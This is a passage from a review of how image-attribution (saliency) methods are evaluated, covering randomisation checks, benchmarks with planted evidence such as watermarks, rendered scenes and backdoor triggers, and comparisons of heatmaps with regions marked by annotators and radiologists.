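| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
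| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette, gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and less sensitive to noise in the image. Smoothing reduced that sensitivity further and kept most of the gain in sparsity. Adversarial training worsened output stability, and smoothing recovered only part of the loss, so ordinary training still has the best value in every row. (Elsewhere the paper gives 4.16 for the smoothed network with Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, which would reverse the result in that row.) On ImageNette, mean and median filters both worked better than the standard Gaussian blur and beat ordinary training.

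The formula may exaggerate the damage because adversarial training is meant to make the network's class scores respond less to small changes in the image. When the scores change less, the ratio rises even if the map changes no more than before.

Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with ROAD and found it higher for the smoothed network than for the ordinary one in five of the six comparisons. But the maps explain different networks, and a network that loses accuracy quickly when pixels are removed will score higher with any reasonable map. Smoothed adversarial training also gave lower accuracy on unaltered images than ordinary training did, at 80.8 per cent compared with 90.9 on CIFAR-10 and 66.6 per cent compared with 96.3 on ImageNette.

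Finally, 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated gradient maps of 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without knowing which network each map came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether it made them trust the classification:

| Training | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
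|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Most of the increase in trust came from adversarial training, and smoothing added only 0.06. The students rated their impressions and did not have to predict a network's behaviour or find its mistakes. They trusted the smoothed networks more, though these make about twice as many errors as the ordinary ones on unaltered images from these two datasets.

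## Tests in which the true evidence is planted

Randomising the weights shows whether a map depends on the network, but not whether it marks the right pixels. To test that, researchers can create cases in which they already know the right pixels. In the pneumonia example, nobody knew beforehand that the network relied on the marker in the corner. But if a researcher adds the marker and makes sure the network needs it, an attribution method that misses the marker is wrong.

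It is difficult to make sure that a classifier uses the planted evidence. Researchers have tried to do so by controlling the images, the labels or the network's connections. The tests described here need no participants, unlike studies that plant shortcuts to see whether people can find faults in a classifier, or the experiment with people for which Baer and colleagues planted evidence in time series.

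### Objects pasted on scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-out objects such as dogs and backpacks at random positions on photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. Their dataset, BAM, has 1,000 images for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

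They then checked what each network relied on. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1 to 9.7 per cent, which is chance for ten classes, while the scene network's rose from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent. When they greyed out the scenes, the scene network's accuracy fell to chance and the object network's improved slightly.

This shows that a pasted dog matters much more to the object network than to the scene network, but it doesn't show exactly how much the dog matters to either. Yang and Kim therefore compared maps in pairs. One of their measures is how much more attribution the object gets in the object network than in the scene network. Grad-CAM had the largest difference among the pixel-attribution methods.

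A finer version of the test used ten scene networks. The first was trained on images in which a dog appeared in every picture of one scene class, the second on images with a dog in every picture of two classes, and so on up to all ten. A dog that appears only in bamboo forests helps identify the scene, but it becomes less useful as it is added to more classes, and useless once it is in all of them. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog declined as the dog became less useful. Guided backpropagation hardly changed, and the dog's edges stayed visible throughout.

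Another measure uses only the scene network. A pasted object should get less attribution than the scenery it covers, and this held most often for Grad-CAM and plain gradients.

For the last measure, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a photograph left the class scores almost unchanged. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients still gave the area much more attribution with the dog than without it in over 80 per cent of images. Yang and Kim count these cases as false positives, but that isn't necessarily right, because parts of the dog could push a score up while others push it down, much as the two pixels can cancel out in the example of Wilming and colleagues. Yang and Kim's measure couldn't detect such cancellation because they kept only positive attributions.

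### A cue the model needs

A network does not necessarily use a cue that predicts the label perfectly. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) trained a network on dogs and birds whose backgrounds matched the label perfectly, and argued that a correct map should highlight only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found that a network trained on those images was highly accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both, so a map that highlighted the dog might have been correct. Cutting out the animal also leaves some information about it in the image, because the hole has the animal's shape.

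Their own design makes the other evidence unreliable. They took photographs of two similar species of bird, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. For each photograph, they kept the label with probability $r$ and swapped it otherwise. Even a classifier that always recognises the species can then be right only a fraction $r$ of the time, or $1 - r$ if it always answers with the other species. The ceiling for any classifier that uses only the original photograph is

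$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1 - r).$$

With $r = 0.7$ the ceiling is 70 per cent. With $r = 0.5$ the new labels are random, so nothing about the bird helps to predict them and the ceiling is 50 per cent.

Next they added a cue that matched the new labels, such as a watermark on every image with a positive label and on no others. A classifier could then be right every time, but only by using the cue. If its expected accuracy is above $p^*$, it must be using the cue.

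A classifier that ignored the cue could still beat the ceiling on a finite test set by luck. With $N$ test images, the probability of getting at least $k$ right is at most

$$\sum_{n=k}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1 - p^*)^{N-n}.$$

Each pair of species had 200 test images. For $p^* = 0.5$ and 190 correct answers (95 per cent), the sum is about $10^{-44}$, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the score.

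The correct region also needs some thought. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could look only at the top and answer "negative" when it finds nothing there, so a correct map of a negative image might highlight an empty strip. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the whole area in which any version of the cue could appear, whichever class the image belongs to. They call it the joint effective region, $R$. The score is the share of absolute attribution that falls inside it:

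$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |A_i|}{\sum_{i} |A_i|}$$

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with $r = 0.5$, each on a random pair of species and one of five cues: a blurred edge, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noise or a watermark. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For these, they expected a share close to 1 from every method they tested (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP).

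None achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent of its attribution in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would place 40 per cent there, so SHAP's score was a little under halfway between chance and perfect. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for instance, can hide an existing watermark but can't add a missing one.

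A network must rely more on the cue as its accuracy rises during training, but in further experiments only SHAP with watermarks showed a clear matching rise in attribution. SHAP also did better when the watermark's lettering was larger, although a developer needs more help with faint artefacts than with obvious ones.

Zhou and colleagues also raised $r$ in steps from 0.5 to 1, so that the bird became informative again. For a perfect classifier, they used the Shapley formula to divide the gain in accuracy over guessing, which is 0.5, between the cue and the rest of the image. Accuracy is 1 with the cue alone and at most $r$ with the rest alone, so the cue's share of the gain is at least

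$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - r)\bigr]}{0.5} = 1.5 - r.$$

SHAP's attribution to watermarks declined as $r$ rose, as expected, but its attribution to the other cues didn't show this trend. This comparison is less informative than the one at $r = 0.5$, because the formula divides accuracy over a whole dataset, while a map describes the score of one image.

Even at $r = 0.5$, the ceiling proves only that the network uses the cue. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the rest of the image is irrelevant when they expect a share near 1. But a network can compare the centre with the edges to tell a dimmed centre from a dark bird. The edges then act as a suppressor, because they help the network interpret the centre even though they don't predict the label on their own, and a faithful map would highlight them too. This explanation for a lower share is less plausible for a watermark,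 because a network can recognise its black and white lettering without using pixels far beyond it.

### Questions about rendered scenes

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, wanted to leave both the network and the images unaltered, so they used a task in which a network answers a question about a computer-generated picture. Each picture shows three to ten simple solids on a plain grey surface, and a typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The answer depends on one object, and the software that drew the picture can identify which pixels belong to it.

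Their dataset has 10,000 pictures, 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 more complex ones. The network, a Relation Network, combines a small CNN for the picture with a text-processing network for the question, and it answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues measured mass accuracy, the share of attribution that falls on the target object, and rank accuracy. For rank accuracy, they take as many top-ranked pixels as the object has and count how many lie on it. These are some of the averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly:

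| Method | Mass accuracy | Mass accuracy, large objects | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

These are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues tuned each method on the same questions used to score it and reported its best variant. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline, but only 0.27 with the usual black one. Relevance propagation had several sets of rules to choose from. Samek, a co-author of the study, is also one of that method's inventors.

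The results conflict with the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, which Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomising a network is too far removed from explaining a real prediction. But both results can be true, because guided backpropagation reconstructs the picture when the weights are random and may still be selective in a trained network, as Yona and Greenfeld found in their espresso and baboon example.

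Grad-CAM probably scores low because it averages the gradients over all positions in the last convolutional layer. This network uses the question to select the object only after that layer, so the averaging discards most of the information about which object it selected.

Arras and colleagues checked whether the network looks only at the target by using questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object. The scores hardly changed, with relevance propagation getting 0.87 and Integrated Gradients 0.70. This supports their choice of target for the other questions, though shadows, which the marked regions leave out, could also help a network identify a shape.

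A network also has to find the tiny cyan sphere before it can describe it, which may involve ruling out other objects. Integrated Gradients placed 97 per cent of its attribution on objects in the picture, so nearly all of what missed the target fell on other objects rather than the background. Some of the attribution to other objects may be an error by the method, and some may correctly reflect the search. Scores were higher when the network was more confident, which suggests that the network's uncertainty accounts for part of the shortfall.

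### Birds with removable parts

CLEVR-XAI uses the same correct region for every network, whereas Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measured what each network relies on. They rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 cartoon-like bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To find out how much the beak matters to a network, they rendered a bird with and without its beak and recorded how far the class score fell.

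This removal test avoids the usual problem of what to put in the gap. Hesse and colleagues removed a random number of parts from the birds in half of the training images and trained the network to accept every species that matched the remaining parts. The training images therefore already include birds with missing parts, such as a beak.

They tested 24 combinations of network and method. For each image, they added up the attribution within each part and calculated the rank correlation between these totals and the measured drops in score. They rescaled the correlation to run from 0 to 1, but the table converts it back, so 0 means no relation. In a further test, they made maps for two other species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. The score is how often a map gives more attribution to the pair belonging to the species it is meant to explain, and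 chance is 0.5.

| Method | Correlation, VGG16 | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Correlation, ViT | Right species, VGG16 | Right species, ResNet-50 | Right species, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
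| Relevance propagation | n/a | n/a | 0.48 | n/a | n/a | 0.95 |

The highest correlation for any combination was 0.58. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the methods tend to find the important parts but rank them poorly. The completeness tests support the first of these conclusions. One test removes every part that the map marks as important and checks whether the prediction changes. With Integrated Gradients, the prediction changed for 85 to 92 per cent of images, depending on the network.

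Removing one part at a time can miss duplicated evidence, as occlusion maps do. Duplication is likely here because only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are species, so a few parts are often enough to identify a bird. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking makes the simplifying assumption that each part contributes separately. Some of the low correlations may therefore reflect this assumption rather than bad maps.

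### Several classes in one picture

Grid tests work with ordinary photographs. A researcher puts four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and asks for the map of one class. Its score is the share of positive attribution $A^+$ that falls in the right cell:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+_p}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in \text{cell } j} A^+_p}$$

A perfect map scores 1 and an even one 0.25.

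The mosaics in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* are similar but contain two photographs of the target class, so the chance score is 0.5. Both tests assume that the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class. This is reasonable for tabby cats and sports cars, but not for Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which look so alike that a picture of one breed may contain evidence for the other. Scores in this study were much lower for the dogs, but that doesn't mean the maps were worse.

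The ranking of methods was fairly consistent from one mosaic to the next. On ResNet-50, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88 for cats and cars and 0.71 for mosaics from all ImageNet classes, compared with at most 0.48 for the removal scores in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. On VGG11, alpha stayed below 0.6. The mosaic score is also easy to exploit, because a map that highlights a single pixel in the right photograph gets a perfect score.

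Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, removed the need for the assumption with a version of the test called DiFull. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classification layers. A pixel in one cell therefore can't influence another cell's class score, so any attribution it receives for that score is wrong. They also put the same class in the top left and bottom right cells, to detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class whether or not the network used it.

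The experiments used VGG19 and ResNet-152 on photographs that the networks had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence, with 2,000 maps per method in each setting. Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score. It averages gradients over the whole grid, which discards their position, and this weakness probably hurt it in CLEVR-XAI too. RISE also did poorly, because it credits a pixel that can't affect the score whenever a random mask leaves it visible together with pixels that do.

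Gradients and Integrated Gradients scored almost perfectly on DiFull because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. A map with random values in the right cell would score just as well. DiFull can therefore show that a method wrongly assigns importance to disconnected pixels, but a high score shows only that the method avoids this error.

On ordinary connected grids, the gradient-based methods did badly, putting almost as much positive attribution outside the right cell as inside it. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage there came from explaining only the last part of the network. Integrated Gradients did about as well when Rao and colleagues applied it to the same late layer. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients for the whole network also scored higher than Grad-CAM when its pixel maps were heavily blurred.

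### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a network, such as "if this small pattern is present, answer 'goldfish'". The attacker installs it by adding the pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and giving them the chosen label. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) presents BackX, a benchmark that uses triggers as known evidence.

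They retrain a network on such images, show it a picture with the trigger, and compute a map of its prediction. They then use the map to choose which pixels to replace with those from the same picture without the trigger. If the map marks the trigger, the replacement should undo the trigger's effect. The clean picture provides natural replacement pixels, so the test doesn't need grey patches. Because the test measures the effect of the replacement, it doesn't penalise a map for marking only the corner of the trigger that the network responds to.

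Yang and colleagues propose that any benchmark should leave the network's function unchanged, keep the images within the usual distribution, provide attributions that researchers can verify, and use a measure that is sensitive to differences between attribution maps. They criticise ROAR for retraining the network and CLEVR-XAI for ignoring shadows. They also argue that an earlier backdoor benchmark, by Lin and colleagues, couldn't guarantee that the trigger alone caused the change in prediction. They give their own backdoor benchmark, BackX, 3.5 points out of 4 and no other benchmark more than 3, but they chose the criteria and did the scoring. Retraining a network to install a backdoor also changes it, so BackX tests how well methods explain the altered network, not the original.

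### How far planted evidence carries over

One objection to all these tests is that planted cues are simpler than natural ones. A watermark has sharp edges and looks much the same in every image, and a cartoon bird has five separate parts. In a real photograph, the evidence may combine texture, shape and background.

Yang and Kim reply that their test is easy, so a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones. Hesse and colleagues compare their dataset to a laboratory, which is useful because it excludes everything irrelevant. They found that using real backgrounds and textured parts made little difference, but they recommend testing on natural images as well.

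The first reply is weaker than it sounds, because a test that is easy for one method may be hard for another. Grad-CAM did extremely badly on CLEVR-XAI, where the objects are often small, but had the highest average score of the methods that Hesse and colleagues tried on VGG16. A failure on planted evidence is informative when researchers can explain it, as they can with Grad-CAM's averaging, and can judge whether the same cause is present in their own network.

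The tests also differ in how closely their ground truth matches what the network uses. In DiFull, the ground truth follows from how the network is built, while FunnyBirds measures it for each network. Zhou and colleagues prove that a network uses the cue, but not that it uses nothing else. CLEVR-XAI infers the ground truth from the task, so if a network solved the task in an unexpected way, a correct map would look wrong.

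### Where the tests agree

The table summarises how the methods did in four of the tests:

| Method | Yang and Kim | Arras and colleagues | Hesse and colleagues | Rao and colleagues, connected grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | Not tested | Best | Strong, on a transformer only | Best |
| Integrated Gradients | Weak | Good | Good on all three networks | Poor for pixels, good at the last layer |
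| Grad-CAM | Best | Worst | Strong on VGG16, weaker elsewhere | Good at the last layer |
| Gradient | Good on two of three measures | Middling | Not tested | Poor |
| Guided backpropagation | Weak | Fairly good | Not tested | Poor for pixels |

Relevance propagation has the most consistent record, and *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* recommends it, along with SHAP, for ImageNet. But it is a family of methods, and Rao and colleagues found that its results vary considerably with the choice of rules. SHAP did best in Zhou and colleagues' experiments but still put nearly a third of its attribution in the wrong place.

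The results for Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients differ too much between these tests to support a general ranking of attribution methods. Zhou and colleagues suggest a more modest use for planted evidence. Before using an attribution method to look for watermarks in a real dataset, a developer would train a network that is certain to rely on a watermark and check whether the method finds it.

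## Comparing maps with regions that people have marked

Planted evidence is rare, but many collections of photographs come with a box or an outline around each object, and radiologists have outlined the abnormal areas in thousands of X-rays and scans. Researchers can therefore compute maps for an ordinary classifier and measure localisation, which is how well the maps match the marked regions. The marks show where the object or lesion is but not which pixels the network used, so researchers disagree about what a good score means.

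### Three ways to score a match

Let $R$ be the marked region and $A_i$ the map's value at pixel $i$, with negative values dropped or made positive. The pointing game looks only at the map's highest value. An image counts as a hit if that pixel lies inside $R$, and the score is the share of hits over $N$ images:

$$\text{pointing game} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Bigl[\arg\max_i A^{(n)}_i \in R^{(n)}\Bigr]$$

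The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map. Its score is the share of the attribution, or "energy", that falls inside the marked region. This is the same measure as Arras and colleagues' mass accuracy.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two areas. The researcher picks a threshold, keeps the set $B$ of pixels above it, and divides the area that $B$ and $R$ share by the area that they cover together:

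$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap R|}{|B \cup R|}$$

Suppose a dog covers 20 of the 100 squares in an image. If the thresholded map marks 10 squares, 8 of them on the dog, the IoU is 8/22, or 0.36. Now suppose the network recognises the dog by its head alone, which covers 5 squares, and a perfectly faithful map marks exactly those. That map scores a hit in the pointing game and 1.00 for energy, but its IoU is only 5/20, or 0.25, because it leaves out the rest of the dog.

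### What a random point would score

All these scores depend on the size of the region. Nishankar and colleagues show how misleading they can be without a chance level for comparison. Their 1,000 photographs come from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. For the pointing game, they replaced each outline with the smallest upright rectangle around it. These boxes covered 59 per cent of the image on average, and a random point landed inside the box 61 per cent of the time.

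On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored 0.92 or more. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three other networks. Because the boxes are large and usually central, almost any compact map with its peak near the middle of the image will do well.

They then measured energy inside the exact outlines, which cover 18 per cent of the image on average, so a random map would score 0.18:

| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing game with boxes | Grad-CAM, energy in outlines | VarGrad, energy in outlines |
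|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Chance | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The maps with perfect scores had only about half their energy on the object, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks, and the ranking of the methods changed between architectures.

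Nishankar and colleagues attribute the drop to the boxes, but they changed both the region and the score. A map can have its peak on the object and still spread half its energy elsewhere, so some of the drop would probably have remained if they had kept the boxes and changed only the score. Unlike the pointing game, the energy score also depends on the scale of the values. If a map is twice as strong on the object as elsewhere and the two areas are equal, squaring every value raises its energy score from 0.67 to 0.80 without changing the order of the pixels. VarGrad is a variance, so its values are on a squared scale, which may explain part of its lead over SmoothGrad.

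Dividing the energy score by the region's share of the image is a simple way to correct for the region's size. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, call this ratio the lift. An even map has a lift of 1, however large the region is. Grad-CAM's energy score of 0.60 on MaxViT-S corresponds to a lift of about 3.3, and its score of 0.27 on EfficientViT-B2 to 1.5.

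### Chest X-rays, with radiologists for comparison

Even an expert doesn't score 1.00 on these measures, because two radiologists rarely draw the same outline. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) therefore measured how well radiologists do at the same task. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of test X-rays to serve as the reference. Three others independently outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point of each.

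The researchers tested seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and occlusion, on groups of 30 CNNs whose results they combined. They scored the maps by IoU and by hit rate, also called the pointing game, and counted only findings that the classifier had correctly detected. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121, a common CNN, generally did best, so they compared that combination with the radiologists.

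In the July 2022 preprint, Grad-CAM's hit rate was on average 29.4 per cent lower than the radiologists', and significantly lower for seven of the ten findings. Its IoU was significantly lower for five findings but significantly higher for two, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For consolidation, its IoU was 56.1 per cent higher than the radiologists'. That is probably due more to the difficulty of agreeing on the edge of a hazy patch than to Grad-CAM's skill.

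Grad-CAM could localise a finding poorly even when the classifier detected it well. The classifier detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but Grad-CAM's IoU for them was 0.163 and its hit rate 0.357. Across findings, though, Grad-CAM localised better when the model was more confident.

Saporta and colleagues released some of their outlines as the CheXlocalize dataset, which researchers still use. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026), which introduces a self-explaining chest X-ray classifier, reports the same hit rate with the radiologists as the benchmark.

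### Small and irregular findings

Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small, had complex shapes, or appeared in several places on one X-ray. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2 per cent lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 65.9 per cent lower.

Part of the reason is the coarse grid on which Grad-CAM works. A target that covers a fraction $\rho$ of the image occupies about

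$$n = \rho H W$$

cells of a feature map with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. On a 7 by 7 grid, a tumour that covers 2 per cent of the image occupies about one cell. After enlargement the map's peak is at the centre of some cell, and a tumour this small may lie between the centres, so the map will miss it even if the network relies on nothing else. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that a target needs to span about two cells in each direction, or four in all, which on this grid is 8 per cent of the image. Their measurements on brain scans and everyday photographs put the turning point between 3.3 and 4.5 cells. Adding a map from an earlier, finer layer raised the pointing-game score by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects but by only 1 point for the largest.

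A faithful map can also have a low IoU when a finding appears in several places. If one nodule is enough for the classifier to predict a lung lesion, the map may mark only that nodule, whereas the radiologists' outlines include every nodule.

### Maps that do no better than an average

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared eight attribution methods against a stricter control than a random map. They averaged all the marked regions in their training and validation images and used the result as the map for every test X-ray. This average shows where the disease usually is but contains no information about the individual patient. As an upper benchmark, they used the marked regions to train separate networks to locate the disease.

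One collection had 10,675 X-rays with outlines of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and the other had 14,863 X-rays with boxes around pneumonia. The score combines precision, the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked region, with recall, the share of the region that the map highlights. It is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall at every threshold. A perfect map scores 1, and a random map scores roughly the region's share of the image.

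| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best attribution method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the marked regions | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Only XRAI, which builds its map from whole image segments, beat the average picture on either collection. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average picture, and the other four methods did worse.

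Arun and colleagues also computed maps for networks with random weights. On the pneumonia X-rays, SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients located the disease better when applied to a random network than to the trained one. Ordinary Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation showed no significant difference between the two. A random network can't recognise pneumonia, so much of a map's score can come from following the visible structure of the chest. XRAI has the same weakness. After full randomisation, its maps were still more similar to the originals than maps of different X-rays were to each other.

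The comparison with networks trained to locate disease puts the attribution methods at a disadvantage, because those networks learned from the same kind of marks that the test uses. Arun and colleagues accept that attribution maps weren't designed to outline disease, but tested them this way because clinical researchers use the maps for that purpose. They recommend a detection or segmentation network for locating disease.

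### Good-looking maps of wrong predictions

Hospital teams increasingly use heatmaps to check a chest X-ray classifier before using it. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) examined what such a team would see when the classifier is wrong. They used VinDr-CXR, a public collection in which several radiologists drew boxes around 14 kinds of finding, and kept only the boxes that at least two of three readers agreed on. They computed 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three classifiers (two CNNs and a transformer).

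When the prediction was correct, the share of attribution inside the boxes was at most 0.153. How poor that is depends on how much of the image the boxes covered. It would be about three times chance if they covered 5 per cent, but no better than chance if they covered 15 per cent.

The audit of errors is more informative. In some false positives, the X-ray showed an abnormality that the classifier mislabelled. The maps for these wrong labels concentrated on the abnormal areas more than the calculated chance level, with a pooled difference of 9.8 per cent. A reviewer who sees the heatmap on a real lesion could easily take it as confirmation of the label. The map may even be faithful, because a network can rely on the right area and still confuse one disease with another.

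Zain and colleagues also divided missed findings into "attentive" ones, where the map highlighted the area, and "blind" ones, where it didn't. For the transformer, 51.4 per cent of the misses were attentive, including every missed case of cardiomegaly, or enlarged heart. Cardiomegaly is a special case because the heart is large and always in about the same place, and a map that marks it doesn't show whether the network judged its size.

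The audit used only one attribution method, and one of the CNNs narrowly failed a weight-randomisation check, with a correlation of 0.512 between its maps before and after randomisation. The audit left out three important findings, pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis, because the researchers explained only each classifier's top prediction. They conclude that a match between map and box is not evidence of a correct diagnosis.

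### Eight datasets in one format

Medical images and everyday objects make up most of the material for these tests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, assembled eight datasets with marked regions in a common format, to cover a wider range of tasks. They tested six attribution methods on two CNNs. The last column gives the highest average IoU that any of the six reached on ResNet-18:

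| Dataset | Task | Images | Marked regions | Best IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-XAI | Man or woman | 5,000 | Drawn by annotators | 0.34 |
| Environment-XAI | Natural or urban scene | 5,000 | Drawn by annotators | 0.54 |
| Disease-XAI | Lung nodule or none | 5,250 | Drawn by radiologists | 0.15 |
| Cancer-XAI | Pancreatic tumour or none | 361 | Drawn by a student, checked by a radiologist | 0.12 |
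| Security-XAI | Banned item in X-rayed baggage or none | 17,654 | Boxes by inspectors | 0.17 |
| Pet-XAI | 37 breeds of cat and dog | 7,390 | Outline of the foreground | 0.19 |
| Action-XAI | 127 activities | 11,511 | Outline of the foreground | 0.44 |
| Object-XAI | 20 kinds of object | 4,318 | Outline of the foreground | 0.54 |

The two medical datasets have the lowest scores, which fits the difficulty with small targets. Zhang and colleagues write that Grad-CAM tends to do better than other methods on these datasets, but in their results it has the lowest IoU of the six methods on both datasets and with both CNNs.

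In three of the datasets, the "explanation" is the outline of the foreground. This assumes that a network should use all of a pet and none of the background, although an annotator asked to justify "Siamese" might mark only the face. The results also include no random or central map for comparison, and some of them are hard to reconcile. On Object-XAI, Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.50, so on average at least half of the area it marked was on the object. But its highest point, which is always in the marked area, was on the object in only 22 per cent of images.

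### What does a low score mean?

Critics of these tests, including Petsiuk and colleagues and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, object that even a faithful map scores badly if the classifier uses the surroundings of the marked region. This could happen with Cancer-XAI, whose normal scans come from one archive and tumour scans from another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using two archives may have introduced a bias. A network could then tell the classes apart by differences between scanners, and a map that accurately showed this would barely overlap with the tumour.

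Those who use the tests reply that doctors need to find out exactly this. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model should call an image cancerous because of the lesion, not an artefact. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, an article on the study by Saporta and colleagues, also says that heatmaps could help physicians see whether a model uses the same areas of an image as they do or irrelevant spots.

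This reply depends on the maps being faithful. Saporta and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether the network or the attribution method caused a low score. A high score is no easier to interpret, because an average of other patients' marks scored well in the study by Arun and colleagues. Someone who only wants to know where the lesion is doesn't need the map to be faithful, but a network trained to find lesions will probably serve them better. Localisation can reveal what a classifier relies on only after other tests have shown that the attribution method is faithful for that classifier.

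Localisation and faithfulness could still be correlated in practice, since many classifiers rely on the object. Zhang and colleagues found a positive correlation between IoU and the insertion area for every method they tested, though it ranged from 0.24 to 0.83.

### Better localisation without clearly better faithfulness

The distinction has practical consequences when developers train a network to produce better maps. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, studied a training method called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency. It rests on the idea that if an image is flipped or cropped, its map should change in the same way. Let $g(x)$ be the Grad-CAM map of image $x$ and $T$ a random crop and flip. Alongside the usual training objective, the network minimises

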